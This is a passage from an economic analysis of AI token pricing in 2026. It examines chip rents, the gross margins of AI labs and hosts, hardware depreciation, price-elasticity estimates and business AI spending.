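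Rents on long leases also depend on expected chip supply, because tenants who expect chips to be plentiful in 2028 won't lock in 2026 rents. The chief executive of Featherless AI, which hosts open-weight models, said he had just signed three- to five-year leases on B200s and B300s at 20% below October's average rent.

#### No trace in token prices yet

Silicon Data's token index fell 18% between 17 and 21 November. The timing doesn't fit a change in chip rents, because the fall began before the export rule took effect and sellers don't renegotiate leases in four days. The index started falling the day after OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra at a 20% lower price. That price cut alone could explain an 18% fall only if nearly all spending went to Astra, so customers must also have moved to cheaper models or used more cached input.

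Open-weight hosts are the sellers most likely to pass on savings from cheaper chips, since they rent their machines and compete on price. overfeed.news' *DeepSeek cuts V4 Flash input price by 65.4%* (2026) tracks DeepSeek's V4 models on OpenRouter. Despite its title, the prices are probably those of other hosts, because DeepSeek had retired V4-Flash by then. The output price of V4-Flash fell from $0.30 to $0.27 between 25 November and 4 December. The output price of V4-Pro's April version fell 4%, from $1.57 to $1.51, in the last week of that period, while its input price varied between $0.53 and $0.89. Traffic switching between hosts causes such daily swings, which would hide a change of a few per cent in costs.

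### How much reaches the buyer, and how fast

A fall in rents lowers a seller's costs only as its leases expire. For example, if a laboratory has five-year leases, a fifth of which expire each year, and new leases cost 35% less, its serving cost would be 7% lower after one year and 14% lower after two. If it had a gross margin of 50% and passed on the full saving, its prices would fall 3.5% after the first year, or about 6% with three-year leases.

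A change in chip rents immediately affects a host that rents by the month, but the short-term rent of a B200 fell by only about 2% in November. Competition would make hosts pass most of that saving on to customers within weeks, though the price cut would be small next to the 22% an agent saves by raising its cache share from 90% to 95%.

A glut of chips hurts rental companies first. A company that bought its chips at the old price and has to rent them out again for 30% less bears the whole loss, and its only recourse is to order fewer chips next time. Those smaller orders eventually reduce Nvidia's sales, and could turn the glut back into a shortage a year or so later.

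China's shortage would take even longer to reach buyers, because sellers keep the machines they already have. But it could greatly raise the cost of serving tokens on new servers. If the $2.8 million rack is a single eight-chip server, each chip costs $350,000. Spread over three years, that is about $13.30 an hour per chip, or nearly $15 with maintenance and electricity. At the slowest speed in the V4-Pro benchmark, with machines busy half the time, a million tokens would cost about 84 cents to serve, slightly more than the 81 cents DeepSeek charges off-peak for the same mix of input and output. If the rack holds four servers, the cost falls to about 22 cents.

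Capacity limits change token prices faster than chip rents do, but only when a seller's machines are fully used. DeepSeek raised its price 13 days after an outage, and its night rate changes back to its day rate every weekday at nine. A seller with idle machines has no reason to raise its price when chips get scarce, and a seller with a 70% margin can cut its price without waiting for chips to get cheaper.

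## Whether the low-price sellers cover their costs

A price list doesn't show whether a low price is a subsidy, as Rolfes points out. A low price can cover marginal cost, or even serving cost, and still fall short of full cost. Financial accounts are a better guide, and Anthropic published its accounts on 26 October 2026 in the prospectus for its stock market listing.

### Marginal cost

The price of nearly every paid token covers its marginal cost. When SemiAnalysis replayed coding sessions on DeepSeek's V4 Pro, the electricity cost about 0.06 cents per million tokens. An agent using DeepSeek's smaller V4.1-Flash off-peak pays about 1.8 cents per million tokens on average, 30 times that electricity cost.

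Free tokens don't cover their cost, and neither do the extra tokens used by a customer on a flat monthly fee. OpenAI has more than 100 million paying users, according to *OpenAI季度营收首次达到100亿美元* (2026), an article on the Chinese financial news site 金融界. *Anthropic*, a company profile by the research firm Sacra, puts ChatGPT's users at more than a billion a week, so about nine in ten pay nothing.

For a seller that rents its chips and has filled them, marginal cost is close to serving cost, because more customers mean another machine.

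### One day of DeepSeek's accounts

On 1 March 2025 DeepSeek published figures for 24 hours of serving its V3 and R1 models, starting at noon on 27 February, Beijing time. It used an average of 1,814 Nvidia H800s, a version of the H100 made for the Chinese market. At an assumed rent of $2 per chip per hour, the chips cost $87,072 for the day. Analytics Vidhya's *DeepSeek #OpenSourceWeek Day 6* lists the R1 prices that DeepSeek used to calculate its theoretical revenue.

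| | Tokens (billions) | R1 price per million | Theoretical revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cached input | 342 | $0.14 | $48,000 |
| Fresh input | 266 | $0.55 | $146,000 |
| Output | 168 | $2.19 | $368,000 |
| Total | 776 | | $562,000 |

DeepSeek divided its theoretical profit of $475,000 by its cost to get 545%. The equivalent gross margin, which is the measure other companies report, is 85%.

DeepSeek's real revenue was much lower than the theoretical figure because V3 cost less than R1, the website and app were free, and prices were discounted at night. DeepSeek didn't publish what it collected. It needed 15.5% of the theoretical revenue to cover the rent. If half the tokens had been free and the other half had sold at half the R1 price, it would have collected about $140,000, or 61% more than the rent.

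The rent covers only the hours when chips were serving customers. The Decoder reported that DeepSeek moved some of them to research and training at night. If DeepSeek had counted all 278 eight-chip servers it used at the busiest time for the whole day, the cost would have been about $107,000, which doesn't change the result much. The $2 hourly rent matters more, since B200s cost several times that by late 2026.

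DeepSeek has changed its models and prices several times since, and the evidence for 2026 comes from benchmarks. Between late April and mid-August, the average price of V4-Pro was 4.8 cents per million tokens for an agent with 90% of its input read from the cache. In the SemiAnalysis test, serving a similar mix cost 0.8 cents on fully loaded GB300s at a slow speed. If the machines were busy only a third of the time, the cost would be 2.4 cents. If DeepSeek's own hardware also cost twice as much per token, the cost would be 4.8 cents and DeepSeek would have just broken even. The August price rise widened the margin over serving cost.

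### Gross margins at Anthropic and OpenAI

Anthropic's cost of revenue in the first half of 2026 was $2.4 billion, on revenue of $16.28 billion, according to Kahn (2026) in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*. That is a gross margin of 85%. A year earlier, the cost was about $1 billion and revenue was about $1.16 billion, a margin of about 12%.

The 85% gross margin depends on how Anthropic divides its computing bill. By Sacra's figures, the company spent about $8.9 billion on compute and infrastructure in the half-year, and at most 27% of that counted as a cost of selling tokens. The remaining $6.5 billion was booked to training, research and other uses. Kahn gives the computing cost of research and development as $9.7 billion, which is more than Sacra's total and probably includes staff. If a quarter of the $6.5 billion was in fact spent on serving customers,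 the gross margin would be 75%.

Anthropic covers its serving cost however it splits its chip bill between serving and training. Even if every chip-hour had gone to serving customers, its margin would have been 45% in the first half of the year and 42% in the third quarter.

The evidence on OpenAI is weaker. Wing's *Who Makes Money When Inference Gets 10x Cheaper?* (2026), an article by a venture capital firm, collects press reports that put OpenAI's gross margin at about 40% in 2024 and 33% in 2025, below its own forecast of 46%. The article puts Anthropic's 2025 gross margin at about 40%.

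Part of any gap between two companies' gross margins can come from accounting, and the largest complication is how they count the cost of free users. Suppose a company takes $100 from paying users and spends $30 on serving them and $25 on serving free users. Its gross margin is 70% if it treats the free service as marketing, and 45% if it treats it as a cost of revenue. The choice matters much more for OpenAI, which has some 900 million free users, than for Anthropic, which earned 79% of its revenue from metered use in the first nine months of 2026.

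Sales through cloud companies also distort the comparison of margins. If a customer pays $100 through a cloud company that keeps $20, Anthropic records $100 of revenue and lists the $20 as an expense. OpenAI records only $80 on some of its partner sales, according to Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI's revenue chasm, explained* (2026). If serving the customer costs $15, both companies have $65 left, but OpenAI's method gives a margin of 81%. Anthropic's gives 85% if the cloud company's cut is a selling expense and 65% if it is a cost of revenue.

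If OpenAI's launch margin on Luna was as high as Anthropic's 85%, it still had a 25% margin after the 80% price cut. But OpenAI hasn't published margins for individual models, and its company-wide margin of 33% in 2025 suggests that it had less room to cut prices than Anthropic.

### Zhipu, MiniMax and the hosts

Two Chinese laboratories, Zhipu and MiniMax, published accounts before they listed in Hong Kong in January 2026. Zhipu's prospectus reports a gross margin of 50% for the first half of 2025, on revenue of 191 million yuan (about $27 million). Nearly all of its gross profit came from installing models on customers' own machines. Its cloud business, which sells tokens, roughly broke even before research and staff costs.

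MiniMax had a gross margin of 23% on revenue of $53 million in the first nine months of 2025. The margin was nearly 70% on sales to developers and about 5% on its consumer apps, which account for most of its revenue. These figures predate the Chinese price rises of early 2026, so current margins could be quite different.

Hosts of open-weight models publish even less. In May 2026, Nishball and colleagues wrote that margins were widening at the hosts Fireworks, Baseten and Fal, but gave no figures. A rough estimate is possible for V4-Pro. Around the start of December, hosts on OpenRouter charged 53 to 89 cents per million input tokens and about $1.51 per million output tokens. With eight input tokens for each output token, that averages 64 to 96 cents per million tokens.

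If a host rents GB300s at $6 an hour and keeps them busy half the time, serving each user 66 tokens a second costs it 34 cents per million tokens, which leaves a gross margin of 47 to 65%. At 120 tokens a second, the cost rises to 86 cents and the margin falls to between -34% and 11%. Hosts can therefore make money at current prices if their customers accept slow answers or their leases are cheap.

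According to Ornn, 18 to 22 companies served each of several popular open-weight models on OpenRouter in September, and the most expensive charged 1.8 to 5.6 times as much for output as the cheapest. Hosts differ in speed, reliability and how coarsely they round the model's weights, so some customers pay more for better service. The more expensive hosts probably earn good margins, while the cheapest may be selling below serving cost to attract customers.

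### What a flat fee does to the price of a token

Claude Pro costs $20 a month. At Opus 5.5's list prices, an agent with 90% of its input in the cache costs about 64 cents per million tokens, so $20 would buy about 31 million tokens. A subscriber who uses 10 million pays $2 per million, and one who uses 100 million pays 20 cents. The seller can also change the price per token by resetting the usage allowance, without changing the fee. Ornn concludes that the list price of a token is the price of use beyond the allowance, but this applies only to subscriptions, which bring in 21% of Anthropic's revenue.

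A few heavy users determine whether a plan makes money. Suppose that of 100 subscribers at $20 a month, 70 use tokens worth $10 at list prices, 25 use $60 worth and 5 use $500 worth. The average is $47 per subscriber, and the five heaviest users account for more than half of the total.

| | Serving cost per subscriber if it is 15% of list price | If it is 62% of list price |
|---|---|---|
| No limit | $7 | $29 |
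| Limit of $200 worth of tokens | $5 | $20 |

The 15% is Anthropic's average in the first half of 2026, and the 62% corresponds to the 38% margin that Nishball and colleagues estimated for the start of the year. At 62%, without a limit, the plan loses $9 a month per subscriber. With a limit, it breaks even, though the limit affects only five people. This helps explain why, as Nishball and colleagues described in May, Anthropic was reserving its programming agent for plans costing $100 or more and blocking outside agent programs such as OpenClaw.

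Companies that resell another firm's tokens at a flat fee have less room to cut prices, because they pay the laboratory's price rather than its cost. The coding tool Cursor reportedly had a gross margin of -23% in the quarter that ended in January 2026, according to Wing. It reached a small gross profit in April with an in-house model for the 80% of requests that don't need a top model.

### Training and staff

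Lorica (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO*, notes that Anthropic's operating results include the cost of training new models. In the second quarter of 2026 the company made an operating profit of $974 million, or 8% of revenue. It covered its full cost while charging some of the highest prices on the market.

Anthropic had an operating loss of $567 million in the third quarter, 3% of revenue. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) links the loss to computing rented on short contracts, which made up half of the company's computing bill. Sacra reports about $2 billion in non-cash charges for matching donations to charity. Without those charges, Anthropic would have made an operating profit of about $1.4 billion.

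The rise in chip rents reached Anthropic through its short-term contracts. The ratio of its revenue to its computing bill fell from 2.08 to 1.72 between the two quarters. If the short-term capacity had cost half as much, the ratio would have risen to about 2.3. Anthropic also cut its prices during the later quarter, and Sacra reports that the cuts reduced revenue by about $600 million. Adding that back raises the ratio only to 1.78, so higher chip costs reduced its margin far more than the price cuts did.

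(Anthropic's net loss for the first nine months was $104 billion, but $94 billion of that came from changes in the value of its convertible notes and similar instruments. These rose with the company's valuation and have nothing to do with the cost of tokens. Its operations brought in $6.6 billion of cash over the same period.)

OpenAI's revenue falls far short of its full costs. Its audited 2025 accounts, as reported in the press, show revenue of $13.07 billion against costs of $34 billion, according to Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up*. About 81% of its cost of revenue went to Microsoft, its largest supplier of computing.

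OpenAI's revenue reached $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, and its operating loss was $10.9 billion, excluding $2.6 billion of stock pay, according to 金融界's *OpenAI季度营收暴增近50%至百亿美元，但亏损仍在扩大* (2026), which relays a Wall Street Journal report. Including stock pay, OpenAI spent $2.35 for every dollar of revenue, compared with about $2.60 in 2025. Its loss before stock pay fell from 150% of revenue to 109% in one quarter, but grew in dollars because costs rose by $4.1 billion and revenue by $3.3 billion. Revenue growth would end the losses only if OpenAI stopped increasing its spending on research and training.

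Zhipu spent about 1.6 billion yuan on research and development in the first half of 2025, more than eight times its revenue. At a gross margin of 50%, it would have needed roughly 17 times its actual sales to cover that spending. Its cloud business had a gross margin of zero, and at that margin no volume of token sales would have covered it.

Anthropic's position could change quickly, because it has promised to buy far more computing than it uses now. By November its purchase commitments and leases totaled about $895 billion, of which $69.8 billion falls due in the 12 months after September 2026. In the third quarter, its revenue was 1.72 times its computing bill and almost covered all its costs. If the whole $69.8 billion became an expense, Anthropic would need about $120 billion of revenue over those 12 months to keep the same ratio. Sacra estimates that its revenue was running at $80 billion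 a year at the end of October.

According to *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* (Tully, 2026), Anthropic can't cancel about 70% of its main infrastructure contracts by value, while many of its customers can leave with little or no notice. These contracts turn serving cost into a fixed cost, because Anthropic would owe the money whether or not it sold the tokens. That would make a price war more severe in a slump.

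### Three years or six

The depreciation in an owned chip's hourly cost depends on how long the owner expects the chip to earn money. Suppose a company buys a GB200 for $54,000, earns $3 an hour around the clock from its tokens, and spends 35 cents an hour on electricity and maintenance. The table shows what the company reports if it depreciates the chip over three years or six, and switches it off after four years in both cases.

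| | Three years | Six years |
|---|---|---|
| Depreciation per year | $18,000 | $9,000 |
| Profit in each of years 1 to 3 | $5,200 | $14,200 |
| Profit in year 4 | $23,200 | $14,200 |
| Loss on switching the chip off | none | $18,000 |
| Total profit over four years | $38,900 | $38,900 |

Cash flow is the same under both depreciation schedules, but the gross margin in the first three years is 20% under the shorter schedule and 54% under the longer one. A seller that assumes a long hardware life can report that its low prices cover its serving cost, then find out later that they covered less of it than its accounts showed.

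Amazon cut the accounting life of its AI servers to five years in 2025. Microsoft extended the life of its data centres from 15 to 25 years. A building can outlast several generations of chips, so Wing is wrong to call these opposite assumptions about the same asset.

Contract prices give some evidence of how long chips will stay useful. Ornn compared the hourly prices of five-year and one-month leases on the same chip. If owners and tenants expect a chip's value to collapse, the five-year price should be far below the one-month price. The last column of the table shows what the prices imply for the fourth and fifth years alone.

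| Chip | Three-year price, as a share of the one-month price | Five-year price | Implied price in years 4 and 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 84% | 80% | 74% |
| H100 | 68% | 60% | 47% |
| H200 | 51% | 44% | 33% |
| B200 | 69% | 54% | 31% |
| B300 | 61% | 54% | 43% |

The A100's averages of 80.2% over 60 months and 84.2% over the first 36 imply an average of about 74% over the last 24. A five-year lease signed in September 2026 would end when that generation of chips is more than eleven years old. Ornn argues that old chips keep earning money because agents and overnight batch jobs can tolerate slow answers, and because anyone can run an open-weight model on whatever hardware is cheapest.

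The share of listed A100s that were rented rose from 74% to 90% between March and September, while the number listed rose by 13%, so customers were renting about 37% more of them. A shortage of newer chips could equally explain the increase, and Ornn doesn't claim to have shown that open-weight models caused it. The A100 has also had longer to lose value. Rents on newer chips probably include a larger scarcity premium, which the market expects to fade, so a steeper fall doesn't mean those chips will wear out sooner.

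A company will keep a chip running as long as its rent exceeds the cost of electricity and upkeep. At today's rent of about $7 an hour for a B200, 31% is about $2.15, several times what the chip costs to run. At these prices, a five- or six-year life looks reasonable for the newer chips too. But Ornn's prices are analysts' estimates, not offers a customer could accept, and they date from August and September.

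The reported fall of 30 to 40% in multi-year rents in November weakens the case for long chip lives, because a long lease is the closest thing to a market forecast of what a chip will earn. Microsoft's five-year lease from IREN is about $2.20 an hour for each chip. After running costs of 35 cents an hour, a chip that costs $54,000 brings in about $81,000 over five years. If the rent were 35% lower, it would bring in only about $47,000, and the owner wouldn't recover the purchase price even before paying for the building and interest. The fall in rents is weaker evidence against long chip lives if tighter credit caused much of it.

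Chip owners bear this risk first. Amazon and Google carry it on their own books, while specialist cloud companies have often borrowed against their chips. Laboratories mostly rent, but according to Tully, Anthropic has begun to buy some chips, so it will have to account for their depreciation.

### Who can pay for losses

Google, Meta, Amazon and Microsoft earn enough from advertising, software and cloud computing to sell tokens below full cost for years. So do Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance in China. At its third-quarter rate, OpenAI loses about $44 billion a year before stock pay, a little over a fifth of the $195 to $205 billion that Alphabet alone plans to spend on capital projects in 2026.

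These companies have less spare cash than they did, however. Wing reports that Alphabet had its first quarter ever of spending more cash than it took in, with a shortfall of $5.9 billion. Amazon went from a surplus of $18.2 billion over twelve months to a deficit of $7.6 billion, and Meta borrowed $24.9 billion and suspended its share buybacks. Most of this was caused by construction, which the companies could slow if they had to. Building less would also reduce the future supply of tokens, so it might support prices more than it hurt these companies.

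Among the independent laboratories, Anthropic has so far avoided competing with these companies on price by charging more for models that customers consider better, and it had $132 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of September. OpenAI depends on investors to keep funding its losses. If they stopped, it would have to cut research and training first, since its gross profit wouldn't come close to paying for them. If the price of an open-weight model falls below the cost of serving it, hosts can switch their chips to another model or stop renting them when their leases expire.

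## Whether cheaper tokens bring in more money

OpenAI spent $2.35 for every dollar of revenue in the third quarter of 2026, so it needs its price cuts to bring in money as well as customers. Revenue is price times usage, so after a 20% price cut, usage has to grow by more than 25% for revenue to rise. After OpenAI's 80% cut to Luna, usage had to reach more than five times its earlier level. Price elasticity, the usual measure of this response, is the percentage change in usage for a 1% change in price. A price cut raises revenue if the elasticity is above one and lowers it if the elasticity is below one.

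Raising profit with a price cut is harder than raising revenue, because serving the extra tokens costs money. Suppose a seller charges $1 per million tokens and pays 30 cents to serve them. If it halves the price and sells twice as many, its revenue stays the same but its gross profit falls by 43%. It would have to sell 3.5 times as many tokens as before to keep the same gross profit. A seller with spare capacity would need a smaller increase, because its marginal cost is small.

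### Jevons and his coal

People who expect cheap tokens to pay off often cite the Jevons paradox. In 1865 the English economist William Stanley Jevons observed that more efficient steam engines had increased coal use, because steam power became worth using in many more places.

Jevons was writing about coal, an input, and the nearest equivalent in AI is chip-hours. Suppose better software doubles the tokens each chip serves, and competition cuts the token price to a third of its previous level. If customers then use 2.5 times as many tokens, the industry needs 25% more chip-hours, as Jevons would expect, but customers spend 17% less. Phillips made the same objection to optimistic investors in November, arguing that Wall Street cares about dollars, even though usage had surged as they predicted.

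Fortune (2026) reported in June that spending on language models had doubled since late 2025, and attributed this to the Jevons paradox. Its evidence was Silicon Data's index, which tracks the average price of a million tokens. If that index doubles, buyers have moved to more expensive models or tokens, but total spending may have risen or fallen.

### Estimates of the price elasticity

*State of AI* plotted the usage of models on OpenRouter against the prices customers paid, and found that a 10% lower price was associated with only 0.5 to 0.7% more usage, an elasticity of about 0.06. If the same relationship held when a seller cut its price, a seller that halved its price would lose nearly half its revenue.

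The study makes no causal claim about price and usage. Expensive models are usually better, so quality raises both price and usage, which hides the effect of price. Customers paid 13 times as much per token for Claude Sonnet 4 as for Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash and used about 45% more of it, but this doesn't show that Google could have gained customers by charging more.

Zhang, Zhang and Xu (2026), in *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital*, used weekly OpenRouter data from February 2024 onwards and compared models after adjusting for ability, speed and other features. They estimated an elasticity of about 0.7, more than ten times higher. This is probably still too low, because benchmarks miss some of what customers pay for, such as reliability.

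Another estimate comes from individual models whose list prices changed. Customers responded slowly, making about 12% of the remaining adjustment each week, so half of the response took more than five weeks. Allowing for this delay, the estimated elasticity is 0.87, with a 95% interval from 0.36 to 1.49. The interval is wide because the price of a given model rarely changes.

A third method estimates elasticity from profit margins. A seller facing an elasticity below one could earn more by raising its price, since it would serve fewer tokens without losing revenue. If sellers set prices to maximise profit, a typical gross margin of 73% implies an elasticity between 1.4 and 1.9. But a company that prices low to win customers, as several did in 2026, isn't maximising current profit, so its margin is weak evidence about demand.

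*The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues, 2025) compares usage across hosts that serve the same model as their relative prices change from day to day. Because the model is identical, differences in ability can't explain the changes in usage. The estimated price elasticity is just above one, which implies that a host gains slightly more revenue when it cuts its price. However, the comparison can't rule out that hosts change prices in response to demand.

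| Method | Price elasticity | Usage if one seller halves its price | That seller's revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Different models compared (*State of AI*) | 0.05 to 0.07 | up 4 to 5% | down 48% |
| Different models, adjusted for quality (Zhang and colleagues) | 0.7 | up 62% | down 19% |
| Changes in a model's own price (Zhang and colleagues) | 0.87 | up 83% | down 9% |
| Hosts of the same model (Demirer and colleagues) | just above 1 | slightly more than doubles | up slightly |
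| Inferred from gross margins (Zhang and colleagues) | 1.4 to 1.9 | up 160 to 270% | up 30 to 85% |

All of these estimates are for a single seller or model whose rivals keep their prices unchanged, so part of its gain comes from those rivals. When OpenAI and Anthropic cut prices within hours of each other, as they did on 22 September, neither takes many customers from the other. The remaining gain is the extra usage that cheaper tokens create across the whole market, which is almost certainly smaller. Demirer and colleagues conclude that there is limited scope for a Jevons effect, at least in the short run. Over several years the response could be larger, because companies need time to build products that were too expensive before.

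Following the whole market over time, by contrast, overstates the effect of price. OpenRouter's traffic grew from 12 billion tokens a week in February 2024 to 164 trillion in October 2026, while the average price customers paid fell by about 17% a year. Crediting all that growth to price would give an elasticity of about 19, which is implausibly high. Models also got much better over that period, and many of the customers are new.

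### What American businesses spent in 2026

Ramp sees both how many tokens its business customers use and how much they pay for them. Their average monthly token spending rose 13-fold between January 2025 and January 2026, according to Ramp's *The tokenmaxxing comedown*. In August and September 2026, usage kept rising while spending stayed flat. Ramp's economist Ara Kharazian told Phillips that this had never happened before.

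Kharazian (2026) reported in *New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1* that spending reached a new peak in October, but only 1.65% above September's. The average price of a million tokens fell 21% over about the same month, so customers must have used nearly 29% more tokens. If they did so only because of the lower price, the elasticity was about 1.07. Some of that growth would have happened at any price, so the true elasticity was probably below one. The average price also fell partly because customers switched to cheaper models, which isn't a price cut.

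Fixed budgets may explain why spending stayed so level. A company that sets its AI budget in dollars buys twice as many tokens when the price halves and spends the same amount, a price elasticity of one. Uber limited employees' AI use after spending its annual budget for Claude Code in four months, according to Axios' *Revenge of the AI bubble* (2026), and an Uber executive said the cost was getting harder to justify. Amazon took down an internal ranking of token use because employees were running pointless tasks to climb it.

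About 1% of businesses provide 80% of what OpenAI and Anthropic earn from companies in Ramp's data, so the heaviest users matter most. Kharazian told Phillips in late November that the companies using AI most were slowing their spending fastest. The evidence for this is mixed. Ramp's *Cracks in the AI Thesis Part 2* put the median monthly spending of the top 1% at $7,205 per employee in August, down 9.7% from July, but noted that many engineers take August off and that later transactions could change the figure.

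By October the same measure was $10,200, up 9% in a month. That puts September's figure at about $9,400, so August's dip was either seasonal or a result of incomplete data. Total spending hardly grew in October, however, which could happen if the very largest buyers cut back while the typical heavy user spent more.

Ordinary companies have much more room to increase their spending. The median firm spent $11.95 per employee in July and $16.32 in October, according to Kharazian's *Cracks in the AI Thesis*, but this 37% rise started from such a small base that it adds little to the total. Engineering teams still account for 72% of the spending that Ramp can assign to a department, and their spending has fallen since the summer. Customer support's share grew from 0.8% in June to 13.3% in October, but Kharazian expects such work to go to cheap, fast models.

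Agents that work day and night could use far more tokens than people do. Stevens (2026), in *No sign of autonomous AI in spending data*, looked for such agents in the weekly pattern of business token use. Use was steady on working days and fell sharply at weekends, like ordinary spending on company cards. The weekend share wasn't rising. People apparently still start and supervise most of the work, so demand is tied to their working hours.

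### Where spending is still rising

The laboratories' own revenue looks much stronger. OpenAI's revenue rose by about half in the third quarter, which included the two months when spending by Ramp's customers was flat. Part of the difference is that Ramp's data cover American businesses, while OpenAI also sells to consumers and to companies abroad.

Quarterly figures can also hide a recent slowdown. If monthly revenue grew 20% a month from April to July and then stopped growing, the third quarter would still be 42% above the second. The fourth-quarter accounts will be a better test.

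Marketplaces and gateways, which pass customers' requests to many models, also report growth. Woolf cites data from the web hosting company Vercel, whose gateway's price per token fell to 43.3% of its April level by October while total spending rose. Customers must therefore have used at least 2.3 times as many tokens. Woolf argues that people are finding more work for models because the models are improving faster than they are getting cheaper.

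Platforms such as OpenRouter are gaining customers, which inflates their growth. In the data that Zhang and colleagues collected, paid revenue on OpenRouter grew about twelvefold in a year, while OpenAI's total revenue tripled and Anthropic's grew about 4.5-fold. Over the same period, the price of a given level of ability fell by about 70% a year. Total spending on AI has clearly grown as tokens got cheaper, but the flat months in Ramp's data coincided with OpenAI's and Anthropic's deepest price cuts.

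### The price of a finished task

The price per token poorly predicts what a customer will pay, because the number of tokens per task also changes. According to Zhang and colleagues, coding agents on OpenRouter used about 41,000 tokens per request in March 2026 and 118,000 in October. If the price per token fell as much as it did on Vercel's gateway, the average request would have cost about 25% more in October than in March.

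Most of those tokens are cached input. When Anthropic cut the cached price of Fable by 75% in September, Woolf estimated that the cost of using the model fell by 70 to 75%. That estimate is too high for most users. An agent that reads 300 tokens for every one it writes would have saved 33% if 90% of its input came from the cache, and 59% if 99% did. Even at 99%, fresh input and output made up a fifth of the bill before the cut.

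A cheap model may also use more tokens per attempt, and it may fail more often, as Rolfes assumed in comparing Muse Spark with Opus 4.8. Suppose an agent has to fix a software bug. Claude Opus 5.5 reads 4 million tokens, 95% of them from the cache, and writes 20,000. GPT-6 Luna needs twice as many of each. Opus fixes the bug 90% of the time and Luna 60%. These token counts and success rates are assumptions, but the prices are list prices from late September.

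| | Opus 5.5 | Luna | Luna first, then Opus if Luna fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average price per million tokens | $0.49 | $0.017 | |
| Cost of one attempt | $1.96 | $0.14 | |
| Cost per finished task, if software checks the result | $2.18 | $0.23 | $1.01 |
| Cost per finished task, if a person checks each attempt for $5 | $7.73 | $8.56 | $8.23 |

Luna's tokens are 29 times cheaper, but its finished tasks are less than ten times cheaper even when checking costs nothing. The two models cost the same per finished task when checking costs about $3.50 per attempt, and Luna is more expensive if an engineer spends $5 worth of time checking each attempt.

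The calculation assumes that a model's second attempt is as likely to succeed as its first. But if Luna fails to fix a bug once, it may fail every time, and then it makes sense to try Luna first and send its failures to Opus. Where automatic tests can check the result, this costs less than half as much as using Opus for everything. Kharazian reports that some businesses now make a standard model the default for all staff. Customers that do this pay less for their work, so the laboratories collect less for it.

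### Who switches, and who still pays for the best

Most companies use one main model at a time. In any given month that Demirer and colleagues studied, more than half of firms used a single model, and most of the others used one for over 90% of their work. But companies replace their main model quickly. Zhang and colleagues found that a leading model's share of OpenRouter revenue halves within twelve weeks of its launch period, and that newer models from rivals take about four fifths of what it loses.

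Price cuts by rivals account for almost none of this loss. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had more than 80% of paid revenue on OpenRouter in early 2025 and lost three quarters of that share within four weeks of its successor's release, although its price never changed. But *State of AI* found that about 40% of people who started using Claude Sonnet 4 or Gemini 2.5 Pro in the first weeks after launch were still using it five months later. Large companies with negotiated contracts probably move more slowly than OpenRouter's customers.

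Customers who switch models mostly move to better ones, and many still pay for the strongest. Ramp's customers spent 69.5% of their token budgets on Opus, Fable, Sol and Astra in October, slightly more than in September. These models' share of tokens fell from 53% in early August to 45% by September, so customers were moving routine work to cheaper models and keeping the expensive ones for the rest. Few went to open-weight models, and only 6.4% of businesses that pay for AI use the platforms that offer them.

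How much share a better model gains depends on the task. Zhang and colleagues measure ability in units of about one year's progress at the frontier. An extra unit multiplies a model's share of programming tokens by about 20, but its share of trivia questions by less than two. Across all uses, a model that is one unit behind would have to be priced at about one-fiftieth as much to keep the same share, or about a quarter as much if the price elasticity is as high as profit margins imply.

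Low prices win business most easily in work such as translation and simple questions, where many models are good enough and customers have little reason to pay extra. In programming, which makes up half of the classified tokens on OpenRouter, sellers gain more by improving their models than by cutting prices. Once customers have adopted a cheap model, its seller may earn more by raising the price. Google raised the price of Gemini 2.5 Flash in July 2025, after an introductory offer.
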